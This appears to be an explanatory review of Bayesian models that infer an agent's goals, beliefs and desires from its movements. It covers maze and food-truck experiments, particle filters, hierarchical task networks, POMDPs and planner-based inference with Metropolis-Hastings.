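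In M3, the agent has a subgoal with probability κ, which is a point it must pass through on the way to its final goal. Otherwise it has a simple goal, as in M1. Because the subgoal can be any square, an observer could explain every wobble in a path by supposing that the agent meant to visit that exact spot. Bayes' rule limits such explanations by weighing how well a subgoal fits the path against its low prior probability. The maze in the first two experiments had 153 squares, so if κ is 0.5, a subgoal at one particular square is about 150 times less probable a priori than no subgoal at all. By the detour weight, a detour that lengthens the path by two units divides the likelihood of a simple goal by about 148 when β is 2.5, the value at which M3 fitted people's judgements best in the first experiment. A detour of that length would therefore be roughly enough to make one particular subgoal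 as probable as no subgoal.

### Three experiments in a maze

Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, while goal C had four possible positions. A wall extended up from the bottom edge between the start and the two corners. In some mazes the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap the alien could pass through.

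A gap in the wall changes what the same path implies about the alien's goal. Suppose the alien goes around the top of the wall. If the wall is solid, the alien has to take that route to reach either corner, and people rated A and B about equally. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B should have gone through it, and people rated B much lower.

In Experiment 1, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway. They chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. In Experiment 2, another 16 people saw 95 animations of longer paths, each with a mark at an earlier point, and rated which goal the alien had in mind at the mark. Experiment 3 had 23 participants, who watched an alien travel to a single visible goal up to four times. After each journey, they rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point, a direct one or one that passed through a possible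 subgoal.

The table lists the correlations between each model's predictions and the average human judgements. They come from cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit its parameters, so having more parameters doesn't by itself raise a model's score.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal earlier | Experiment 3: next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
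| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

H came very close to M2 in the first two experiments, though the differences were statistically significant. Most paths led fairly directly to one goal, and on those all the models made similar predictions. H differed from M2 mainly in a group of trials in the mazes with a gap, at the tenth and eleventh steps, and these trials account for all of H's large errors. By the tenth step, the alien had passed the wall and its latest moves suited A and B equally well, so H rated the two goals nearly the same. In the trials where the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A almost twice as likely as B, as did M2. If the eleventh step was clearly towards B, people, M2 and H switched to B immediately, M3 did so only weakly, and M1 still rated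 A more likely.

So the evidence that people use the whole path, not just its end, depends heavily on a small set of cases that Baker and colleagues designed for the purpose. The cases are convincing, but the alien left a visible trail on the screen, so nobody had to remember which way it had gone. Someone glancing at strangers in a station might behave more like H. H's success is also consistent with the idea that people reason about routes, because H is a version of M2 and still uses the planner to judge whether the last step was sensible for each goal, given the walls. The comparison mainly tests whether people remember and use the earlier steps. An engineer who only needs to follow people walking straight to their destinations could use H and lose very little accuracy.

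M1 and M3 do worse in Experiment 2 because both assume one final goal for the whole path. They therefore give the same answer wherever the mark is, whereas people's answers changed along the path. The best-fitting value of γ was also higher, at 0.65 instead of 0.25. The wording of the question may explain some of this, because asking which goal an alien had in mind at a certain moment suggests that it had a different goal at another.

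In Experiment 3, M1 always predicted the direct path, and its correlation with people's answers was about zero. Baker and colleagues had to extend M2 and H before these models could predict new journeys. The extended models represented each apparent errand as a change of goal, so they predicted more arbitrary changes in future. M3 inferred subgoals where people did. People became more confident of a subgoal when the alien made a larger detour and when several journeys from different places passed through the same point. When an obstacle could explain the bend in the path, people mostly continued to expect the direct route.

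No single prior performed best in all three experiments, so an observer needs a way to choose one. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the type of prior as another unknown and inferring it from the paths. For each experiment, they calculated how probable all the paths were under each model. In all three, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements. This agreement held only for the best model. In Experiment 2, M3 explained the paths nearly as well as M2 and far better than M1, yet it predicted people's judgements hardly better than M1 did. Three experiments with four models are also limited evidence.

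### Goals that combine other goals

Goals can be combined in many ways besides a subgoal followed by a final goal. For example, someone might want either tea or both coffee and milk (in any order), followed by a scone. In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) build such goals by joining places with "and", "or" and "then". Their prior gives longer expressions a lower probability. For each expression, the model lists the orders of visits that would satisfy it and assumes that the agent tends to choose the one that takes the least effort.

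Suppose an agent goes to A and then to C, when going to C first would have been just as easy. An agent that wants "A then C" always takes this path, whereas one that wants "A and C" takes it half the time. The path therefore favours "A then C" by two to one. If the agent takes the same path the next day, the ratio becomes four to one. The 33 participants were likewise more confident that the order mattered after seeing the path twice.

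Over 19 trials, the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a version that had the same prior but checked only whether the path satisfied the expression. Both versions gave short expressions higher prior probability, so the comparison shows the value of the likelihood more than that of the prior. The confidence interval for the difference barely excluded zero. Participants also rated only the model's three highest-ranked expressions in each trial, so they could not favor an explanation outside those three.

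### When nobody can write the list

Three connecting words are enough to form an unlimited number of possible goals. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues therefore used a finite set, built up from the shortest expressions. This is feasible when the goals involve three places on a map, but it would take far too long for most of the things people do.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) use the agent's progress to suggest goals. They tested this with a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses it without a list of answers. Each scenario allowed between 145 and 807 English words, and an exact Bayesian observer would have to simulate the agent's plans for all of them.

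Their program keeps only a few guesses at a time. It is a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks a small set of weighted hypotheses and reweights them as observations arrive. After each move, it does the following:

1. It looks at the partly built words and proposes completions, using statistics on which letters tend to occur together.
2. It checks each new proposal against everything the agent has done so far, using a model of planning, and gives it a weight.
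3. It updates the weights of its older guesses according to how well they explain the latest move.
4. It draws a fresh set from all of these, favouring those with high weights, so that poor guesses tend to disappear.

The second step weights each goal by the joint probability of the goal and the observed moves, divided by the probability of proposing that goal. The program proposes some words much more often than others, so without the division, a word's total weight would depend on how often it was proposed as well as on how probable it is.

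For example, the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", and the program proposes "pink". Then the agent puts "t" on top of the "p" block. "Pink" still fits the letters "ink", but an agent trying to spell it would be unlikely to cover the block it needs next. The planning model therefore gives that move a low probability, and the program discards "pink". The program can also add a word later that it didn't propose at first, which isn't possible with a fixed list of places.

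The prior comes from how common each word is in written English, but raw frequencies matched people's guesses poorly. Flattening them with a temperature of 4, which in effect takes the fourth root, fit best. A word that is 10,000 times as common as another then has only ten times its prior probability. People apparently expect a word game to use rarer words than ordinary text does, so a prior taken from whatever data are available may not match their expectations.

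Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 people each play 8 of 16 scenarios and compared their guesses with the program's. Similarity was 1 for identical sets of probabilities and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The program scored highest, at 0.35, with two guesses at a time. Exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and proposals without the planning check scored at most 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

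These differences are small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the program to resemble people. Scenarios like the one with "pink", where a word fits the letters but not the moves, are more informative. There, both people and the program were much more accurate than proposals alone, which suggests that people do check their guesses against the agent's plans. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left out 139 of the 800 responses because the player had added guesses without ever removing any. They took this as a failure to follow the instructions, but leaving these responses out also removed the ones that looked least like filtering.

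The method needs a good source of goal proposals. This is easy to provide in Block Words, where half a word is visible on the table and a dictionary lists the possible endings. An observer watching a person walk into a supermarket has much less information from which to propose goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could eventually supply knowledge of which subgoals go together in other settings, but they did not test this.

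### Hierarchies of tasks

Another way to manage a long list of candidate goals is to use the structure of the activity. A cook who chops an onion may be making soup, and the soup may be part of a three-course meal. Planning models called hierarchical task networks describe how large tasks break down into smaller ones and finally into single actions. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) use these networks in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* to compute a posterior over tasks. An earlier program by Höller and colleagues could only report whether a task was compatible with the observed actions, and returned a single answer.

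The 2026 framework accepts any prior over tasks. In its main test, which involved cooking, every meal had the same prior probability. There were over 1,000 possible meals, made by combining 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, so each had a prior probability of less than 0.001.

The likelihood has three stages. First, the agent chooses how to break down each task, preferring ways that take less effort (in the cooking test, all ways were equally probable). It then carries out the actions in a random order, as far as the recipe allows. Finally, the observer sees some of the actions without knowing how much of the plan remains.

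This last stage brings back a preference for short tasks, even though the prior is equal, because the model assumes that the agent is equally likely to be at any point in its plan. If the observer has seen four actions that fit both a plan of 9 actions and one of 19, the chance of being four actions in is 1/10 for the first and 1/20 for the second, so the shorter plan is twice as probable. In general, a plan gets a weight of 1/(length + 1), which is close to the Sokoban formula's 1/(length + 5). The first weight is part of the likelihood and the second is part of the prior, so an observer who used both would count the preference twice. Whether the preference is justified depends on how the observer came to be watching. Somebody who looks into a kitchen at a random moment is more likely to find a long task in progress than a short one, which roughly cancels the shorter plan's advantage.

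Computing a likelihood for 1,000 meals would take too long, so the program shortlists five. It runs a planner to find a plan that fits the observed actions, records which meal the plan was for, removes that meal and repeats until the list is full. All other meals get zero probability, at least until the program makes a new shortlist. Because the planner searches for low-cost plans, this step also favours short tasks.

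The shortlist is the main weakness early on. When the observer had seen the first 20% of the actions, the correct meal was on the list in only 22% of cases. This rose to 73% at 40% of the actions and almost 100% at 60%. With 20% of the actions visible, the program's top choice was correct in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6% for the program by Höller and colleagues. With 80% visible, the older program was ahead, with 91.5% against 80.3%. The test agents had followed optimal plans, which suited the older program better. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the correct meal was among their program's top three far more often than the older program found it, but a program that gives three answers is obviously more likely to include the correct one than a program that gives a single answer.

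A model that allows combinations of tasks can explain a stray action by adding another task, just as M3 can by adding a subgoal. Zhang and colleagues took a recording of an agent making spaghetti carbonara and inserted one stray action, adding milk to a second pan. The older program concluded that the agent was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. In the new framework, the milk can count as an irrelevant action that makes carbonara somewhat less probable without ruling it out. This requires a planner that can insert irrelevant actions into a plan. Zhang and colleagues did not have one, so this part of their framework remains a mathematical result.

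## What if the agent believes something false or cannot see everything?

Every model so far assumes that the agent has a correct map. Such an agent would never walk to an empty place hoping to find something there, but people often do. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) centers on a walk of this kind.

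A student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

This route would be silly for someone who knew where the trucks were, since it ends at a truck he had already passed. The models in the previous section could explain it only by erratic steps, changes of mind or an errand at the corner of the building. People who watch the animation have a better explanation: they judge that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. An observer that considers only the trucks on campus as goals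 can't reach this answer, because the Mexican truck isn't there.

Allowing for false beliefs makes the problem harder, because many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same movement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (*Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2011) give the example of Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

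The student's case has the same ambiguity. Suppose looking behind the building adds eight steps to his trip, whatever he finds there. Let p be the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being there, and d the extra steps he would walk to eat Mexican food instead of Korean. Looking is worth the effort if p × d is more than 8. If he thinks the chances are even, he will look when d is above 16, but if he gives the truck a 10% chance, he will look only when d is above 80. The detour is evidence about p × d, and the observer needs a further assumption to separate p from d.

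### Seeing, updating and planning

The 2017 model treats the student's decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state and acts on its beliefs about the rest. The student always knows where he is standing but not what is in the hidden spot.

The model begins with what the agent can see, which is everything in an unbroken line of sight, in all directions. The 2011 version adds a small chance that the agent fails to notice something in plain view.

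He then updates his beliefs. A belief here is a probability for each thing that could be in the far spot: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. After each look, he applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in y ∝ P(what he sees | his position, y) × old belief in y

where y is one of the three possibilities. While the building blocks his view, he would see the same thing whatever was behind it, so his belief stays the same. Once he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, his belief in the Mexican one drops to zero.

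Finally, he plans by weighing the value of eating at each truck against the small cost of each step. He tends to choose the action with the highest expected value given his beliefs, though the softmax rule allows for mistakes. Because his plan accounts for what he might learn on the way, the model produces searching behavior without a separate goal of gathering information. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the wall has a window that he can look through but not climb through. If the window is closer than the corner, the model predicts that in some cases he will go there first.

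The observer runs all this backwards. For a single action A, the posterior is

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

B₀ and B₁ are the student's beliefs before and after he looks, D is his desires, O is what he sees and S is the situation (his position and the real contents of the parking spots). From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side describe planning, updating, seeing and the observer's prior. For a longer walk, the observer repeats the calculation at every step, holding the desires fixed and letting the beliefs change. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* shows, for its own 2024 version of this posterior, that if the agent's beliefs always match the truth, the observer has to infer only the goal and the states. The earlier MDP models are therefore a special case of this one.

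A small calculation shows why the observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose the student gives the Mexican truck a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, and that Mexican food is worth either 20 or 100 extra steps to him. The observer initially treats the four combinations as equally likely, ignores the Lebanese truck, and applies the softmax rule with β = 0.5 to a single choice between looking and going straight to the Korean truck.

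| Belief that the truck is there (p) | Extra steps it is worth (d) | Net gain from looking | Probability of looking | Posterior after he looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The detour raises the probability of the strong preference from 0.50 to 0.69. If the observer then learns that the student thought he was unlikely to find the truck, the probability rises to 0.94, because only a strong preference would make the detour worthwhile at those odds. If the observer learns instead that he thought the chances were even, the probability falls to 0.58.

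In the full story, the student might also have gone round the building for Lebanese food. But he turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, which rules this out. The only explanation left that makes sense of the whole walk is that he likes Mexican food and had some hope of finding it.

### The food-truck experiment

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 78 animations of such walks, with different buildings, starting points, trucks and paths. After each one, the participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought, before he set off, was in the far spot. The analysis covers 73 of the animations, leaving out five in which the student took a longer route that no belief or desire could explain.

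In a second experiment, described below, people had to work out where three food carts were from how someone searched for them. The table shows each model's correlation with the average human judgements on scenarios not used to fit that model.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
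| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model without false beliefs was bound to do badly on the belief ratings, so its score of −0.02 mainly confirms that people didn't just report what was really in the far spot. The drop from 0.91 to 0.72 on desires is more informative, because it means that an observer who ignores false beliefs also misjudges desires. The agent in the model must be able to update its beliefs too. In 2011, Baker and colleagues tested a version in which the student's first belief never changed. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model at the time.

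The full model also matched people's finer judgments. If the student goes straight to the Korean truck, the model and people both infer that he probably likes it best, but they infer little else. If he looks round the corner, finds an empty spot and comes back, both infer that he was hoping for one of the missing trucks, but neither can determine which one.

But the 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, such as "looks, then returns to the near truck", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. After Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had a correlation of only 0.07 with the desire ratings, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 with the belief ratings. So the figure of 0.91 is really evidence that the model gets about seven types of scenario right.

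The motion heuristic predicts each rating from how far the student moved towards each spot, without representing a mind. Its ten weights come from a regression fitted to the participants' own ratings. On beliefs it practically tied with the full model, 0.77 to 0.78, so the direction of the walk is enough to predict most of what people say about beliefs in these scenes. For example, if the student goes behind the building, they say he thought something good was there. The belief ratings alone therefore can't establish that people reason about a mind.

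The tie also doesn't show that people use the heuristic. Its predictions mostly fall into two clusters and vary little within them, but the correlation can still be high if people's ratings also fall roughly into two groups. The heuristic had the lowest score of all the models on desires, although the same people rated both desires and beliefs after the same animations. It also learned its weights from scenes very similar to the test scenes, so a better test is whether the approach works on a different kind of question.

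### Learning about the world from someone else's search

In the second experiment, 176 participants recruited online saw a map of a building with food carts in the north, west and east, but couldn't see which cart was where. They knew that the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and would search until he found the best one open. A and B might be closed, but C was always open. The six arrangements of the carts and four combinations of open and closed gave 24 possible worlds. For each of 19 scenarios, participants rated how likely each arrangement was.

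In one scenario, the agent sees the north cart, walks on until he can see the west one, then returns to the north and eats there. He passed up the north cart at first, so it isn't A. If it were C, he would have looked in the east for something better, so it must be B. The west cart must be A, and closed, because if it were C, A would be in the east and he would have gone to check. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the full model strongly favored it too.

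Even with 48 weights refitted for this task, the heuristic's correlation was only 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. The 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.83 for the heuristic and 0.86 to 0.94 for the full model. The intervals narrowly miss overlapping, which makes this the best evidence in the study that people model what the agent sees and believes. In practice, an observer can use an agent's movement to learn about things that only the agent can see, much as a driver may guess from another car's braking that there is something in the road.

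People can also infer mental states when they see no movement at all. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, models how they do this from traces, such as a door that someone left open. The model reconstructs the actions that could have left the trace, and it too predicted people's judgements better than a simple rule based on cues.

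Outside the laboratory, the observer usually knows much less about what the agent can see. In the first food-truck experiment, the screen showed the student's field of view at every step. The student was also alone on campus, whereas a real student might walk round the building to avoid an ex-girlfriend. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) criticises the standard tests for leaving out such social context, and adds beliefs about relationships to the model. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) presents a model that infers people's changing beliefs from their actions in real wildfire evacuations, and predicts those actions better as a result. Nobody recorded what the evacuees believed, so the better predictions support the inferred beliefs only indirectly.

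### Why POMDPs are expensive

A program needs only one value for each square to plan for an agent that knows its state. If the agent is unsure, the program needs a value for each combination of a square and a belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Rounding the probabilities makes the number of beliefs finite, but this helps only when there are few possibilities to be unsure about. Rounding to tenths leaves 66 possible beliefs about a spot with three possible contents, but about 93 million about the 24 worlds of the second experiment.

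The observer has to do this many times, because people with different desires plan differently. The 2011 version allowed seven levels of liking for each of three trucks and computed an approximate solution for each of the 343 combinations. Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices over time face the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inference requires solving the decision problem repeatedly, and that the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state.

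Baker and colleagues used approximate solvers, which computed values on a grid of beliefs in the first experiment and only at selected beliefs in the second. They acknowledge that optimal planning in POMDPs is intractable in general, though approximate solvers can handle some problems with millions of states. They also don't claim that people carry out the full calculation. For example, someone watching the student could first work out what he likes, then use that to infer what he must have believed.

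One shortcut is to let the agent act as if its best guess were true, which engineers call certainty equivalence. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), this is optimal when the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed and costs are quadratic. Beliefs are also easy to calculate in that setting. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) says the strategy is generally suboptimal in nonlinear systems.

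A student who plans as if his best guess were true, and who gives the Mexican truck a 10% chance of being there, would go straight to the Korean one, even if Mexican food were worth 100 extra steps to him and looking had a positive expected gain. He would look only if he already expected to find the truck, so an observer who assumes that people plan this way will take every search as a sign of confidence. The shortcut does let the observer use an ordinary planner, and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a similar one, choosing actions by the estimated cost of the best plan from the state the agent believes it is in.

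Other researchers try to avoid building and solving a new model for each setting. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate a few hypotheses and estimate the factors in the posterior. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to infer beliefs and desires from paths.

### Wrong ideas about the controls

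The student was wrong about where a truck was, but people can also be wrong about what their actions do. Someone steering a drone or a robot arm may know where everything is and still misunderstand the controls. If she pulls a lever that she thinks turns the drone right but that actually turns it left, an observer who knows the real controls will conclude that she wants to go left, and will become more confident of this each time she pulls it.

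*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) first infers how the user thinks the controls work, then infers her goal. In the first stage, the user performs tasks with known goals. The program searches for a set of rules about what each action does that would make her actions nearly optimal, again using a softmax rule. In the second stage, where the goal is unknown, the program infers what she expected each button press to do and treats that as what she wants.

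The first stage needs several tasks. If the program has seen her head for only one target, it can explain all her button presses by assuming she thinks every button leads straight to that target. This explanation fails with several targets, because the same rules have to explain her presses for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the rules so that each button could only have an effect that some real button has. This helped when the user's confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed results when it varied from place to place.

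In one simulation, the arrow keys changed the speed of a moving point, but the simulated user believed that the keys set the speed directly and that the point had no inertia. The user therefore kept overshooting the target and swinging back. The program correctly inferred both false beliefs. In another simulation, on a grid with scrambled controls, a standard method that assumed the user understood the controls failed to learn what the user valued. It succeeded once it was given what the user believed the controls did. Learning the user's beliefs and values at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning them in two stages. This agrees with a theoretical result cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), that it is generally impossible to infer both what people want and how they choose from behaviour alone.

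Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then replaced each action with the one whose real effect came closest to the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, they landed far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

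The assistance clearly worked, but its success is weaker evidence that the players held the inferred belief. It reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with ordinary reflexes. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real physics is too hard to compute with. The observed actions would be the same either way. The method also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change with practice, and in the continuous tasks it described those beliefs with at most seven numbers.

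Later theoretical work examines how much an agent's choices reveal about its model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the choices of an agent that optimises only its next step put no useful limits on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. A 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the first paper's main result, which concerns agents with longer-term goals, to agents that see only part of the state. These results concern an agent's complete policy, meaning its choices in every situation, and an observer with one partial trajectory has far less information.

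Robotics methods still commonly assume that people understand the robot. *MILE* (2025), in which robots learn from the moments when a person takes over, relies on this assumption and lists it as a limitation. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), the robot and its user instead resolve differences in their understanding together, and the robot explains its own model of the world and of what it can do.

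## How can a route-planning program serve as the model of the agent?

Even an observer who assumes that the agent knows the map may have to do a lot of planning. An office floor 50 metres square contains 250,000 10-centimetre squares, and an MDP method needs a value for every one of them, for each goal. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues see this as a fundamental obstacle to applying MDP methods to larger problems, especially when a program has to repeat the calculation many times during inference. A person crossing the floor enters only a few hundred of the squares, so nearly all the values are for places the person never goes.

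An observer can use a route-planning program as the model of the agent. Game developers and roboticists already have fast programs that find a single route around obstacles. Many of these planners make random choices, so repeated runs with the same start and goal give different routes. The observer treats the planner's output as a probability distribution over paths, so the likelihood of a path, given a goal, is the probability that the planner would produce it.

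Ramírez and Geffner used their planner only to compute costs, and they needed a list of candidate goals. In the 2017 model, the goal can be any point on the map, and the planner produces a complete movement, including its timing.

### A planner that makes random choices

The planner works on a square map with polygons for obstacles. Its core is a rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, a technique that Steven LaValle introduced in 1998. With the settings from the first example below, it does the following:

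1. It grows a tree of connected points from the start. In each round, it picks a random point on the map, finds the nearest point in the tree and goes a random fraction of the way from there towards the new point. If no obstacle is in the way, it adds the place it reaches to the tree.
2. After 2,000 rounds, it starts checking whether each newly added point has a clear line to the goal. The first one that does completes a route. If none does within 10,000 rounds, the planner reports that it found no path.
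3. It simplifies the route by removing any corner that the agent could skip by walking straight from the point before it to the point after it.
4. It refines the route by nudging the remaining corners at random, 1,000 times over, and keeps a nudge only if the route becomes shorter and stays clear of obstacles.
5. It repeats all of this ten times and keeps the shortest route.
6. It moves the agent along the route at a constant speed and records where the agent is at each moment of observation. An agent that arrives early stays at the goal.

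Changing how much the planner searches and refines has an effect similar to changing β, though no setting corresponds to β exactly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sampled 60 routes at each of three settings. With one tree and no refinement, the routes varied widely. With one tree and 1,000 refinements, they clustered around a few routes that small nudges couldn't improve, because a nudge can't move a route to the other side of an obstacle. With ten trees and 1,000 refinements, they concentrated on the shortest route. An observer can therefore model a careless agent as one that plans only briefly.

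The analogy with β is imperfect because a route's probability here depends on how easily a random tree finds it, as well as on its cost, which is all that matters under the softmax rule. Few random points will lead a tree through a narrow doorway, so a planner that makes only one or two attempts may often miss a short route through it. An observer who uses that planner would underestimate how many people go that way.

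Picking the random points alone takes more than 40,000 random numbers per route (two coordinates, at least 2,000 rounds and ten trees). Many different sets of numbers lead to almost the same route. To get the exact likelihood, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them:

P(path | G) = ∫ P(path, u | G) du

where u is the complete record of the planner's random choices. This integral is intractable. Researchers call such a model "likelihood-free", which is slightly misleading, because the likelihood exists. A computer can easily produce paths from the model but can't work out how probable a given path was.

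Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use probabilistic programs, which make random choices and are written in a system that can infer those choices from observed results. To model a drone, the program picks a random goal, calls the planner and adds measurement error to the positions. Each of the main examples takes at most 50 lines of such code. Most probabilistic programming languages, including Stan and Church, must be able to compute the probability of every random choice, so they can't treat the planner as a single choice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used Venture, a platform without this restriction, and called a planner written in the faster language C. They still needed inference methods that don't require the likelihood.

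### How Metropolis-Hastings works

Both of their methods extend the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a posterior that is too complicated to calculate directly. The algorithm starts with any hypothesis h. It then repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis h′ and either moves to it or stays where it is. The probability of moving is the following ratio, or 1 if the ratio is greater than 1:

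[P(h′) × P(data | h′) × m(h | h′)] / [P(h) × P(data | h) × m(h′ | h)]

Here m(h′ | h) is the probability of proposing h′ from h. The two m terms correct for a proposal method that suggests some hypotheses more often than others. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out. In the long run, the proportion of time the algorithm spends at each hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability.

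For example, when the agent on the grid had walked four steps east, the detour weights were 1 for goal A and 0.135 for goal B. Suppose the priors are equal and the algorithm always proposes the other goal. From B it always moves to A, and from A it moves to B with probability 0.135. In the long run it moves equally often in each direction, so it must spend 1/0.135 times as long at A as at B. It therefore spends 88% of its time at A, which matches the posterior probability of A found earlier.

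With two goals, this is a roundabout way to do a division. It becomes useful when the hypothesis can be any point on a map, or two people's destinations at once, because the program doesn't have to go through every possibility.

### Making the unknown likelihood cancel

The ratio contains likelihoods, which the planner can't supply. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' first method, *cascading resimulation*, arranges the proposals so that the unknown terms cancel.

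The hypothesis now consists of a goal g and a complete path z, and the data are the noisy observed positions o. The program proposes a new goal g′, then runs the planner to get a new path z′ to it. The probability of proposing this pair is m(g′ | g) × P(z′ | g′), because the planner itself produced z′. The ratio is therefore

[P(g′) × P(z′ | g′) × P(o | z′) × m(g | g′) × P(z | g)] / [P(g) × P(z | g) × P(o | z) × m(g′ | g) × P(z′ | g′)]

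The unknown P(z′ | g′) is in both the top and the bottom, and so is P(z | g). After cancelling them, what remains is

[P(g′) × P(o | z′) × m(g | g′)] / [P(g) × P(o | z) × m(g′ | g)]

Every term here is easy to compute. P(o | z) depends only on the measurement error, which is the distance between each observed position and the path. If the program also draws its new goals from the prior, the goal terms cancel too, and it only has to compare how well the two paths fit the observations. The method is called "cascading" because the program must also rerun any other random component that depends on the new path and has no computable likelihood.

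The drawback is that the planner produces each new path without using the observations. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1% of the map's width and there are ten observed positions. A path that misses each position by 2% of the width has a likelihood e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times lower than one that passes through them all. The program will nearly always reject such a path, even if it leads to the true goal. This can make the method very slow when the planner's routes vary, but it matters less when they are almost the same every time.

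### Estimating the likelihood

The second method, *nested inference*, replaces each unknown likelihood with an estimate. The program guesses which random choices the planner might have made to produce the observed movement. It draws K such guesses from a distribution q, which can depend on the observations, and calculates

estimated P(o | G) = average of P(uₖ, o | G) / q(uₖ)

Dividing by q corrects for guesses that q produces too often. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the true value, as long as q gives some probability to every choice that could have led to the observations.

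Suppose the planner passes a pillar on the left or the right with equal probability, and the observed steps have a probability of 0.2 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The true likelihood of the steps is then 0.1. If q picks each side with equal probability, the estimate is 0.2 half the time and 0 the other half. If q takes account of the steps and picks left 90% of the time, the estimate is about 0.11 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Both estimates average 0.1, but the second varies much less.

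Cusumano-Towner and colleagues prove that using random estimates in the ratio doesn't distort the results. They treat the guesses as part of the hypothesis and show that the procedure is then an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, whose results for the goal alone follow the correct posterior. The program has to keep the estimate for its current goal until it accepts a new proposal, so if an estimate is far too high, the program may stay at that goal for a long time. With a poor q, the program converges slowly, but still to the correct posterior.

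A neural network can learn a good q. To train it, the program runs the planner many times with random goals and records the random choices and resulting movement from each run. The network learns to predict the choices from the movement and the goal. The program can generate as much training data as it needs this way. However, someone has to modify the planner to record its choices, which slightly weakens the claim that the method can use any existing planner as a black box.

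### Drones, walkers and an imagined wall

In the first example, a simulated drone follows the same observed path near an enclosure on two maps. On one map, the enclosure has openings at the top and the bottom, and the program infers that the drone's goal is outside, since a drone headed inside would have used the bottom opening. On the other map, the bottom is closed, and a significant fraction of the inferred goals are inside. The reasoning is the same as in Baker and colleagues' mazes, but the program has no grid and no list of goals.

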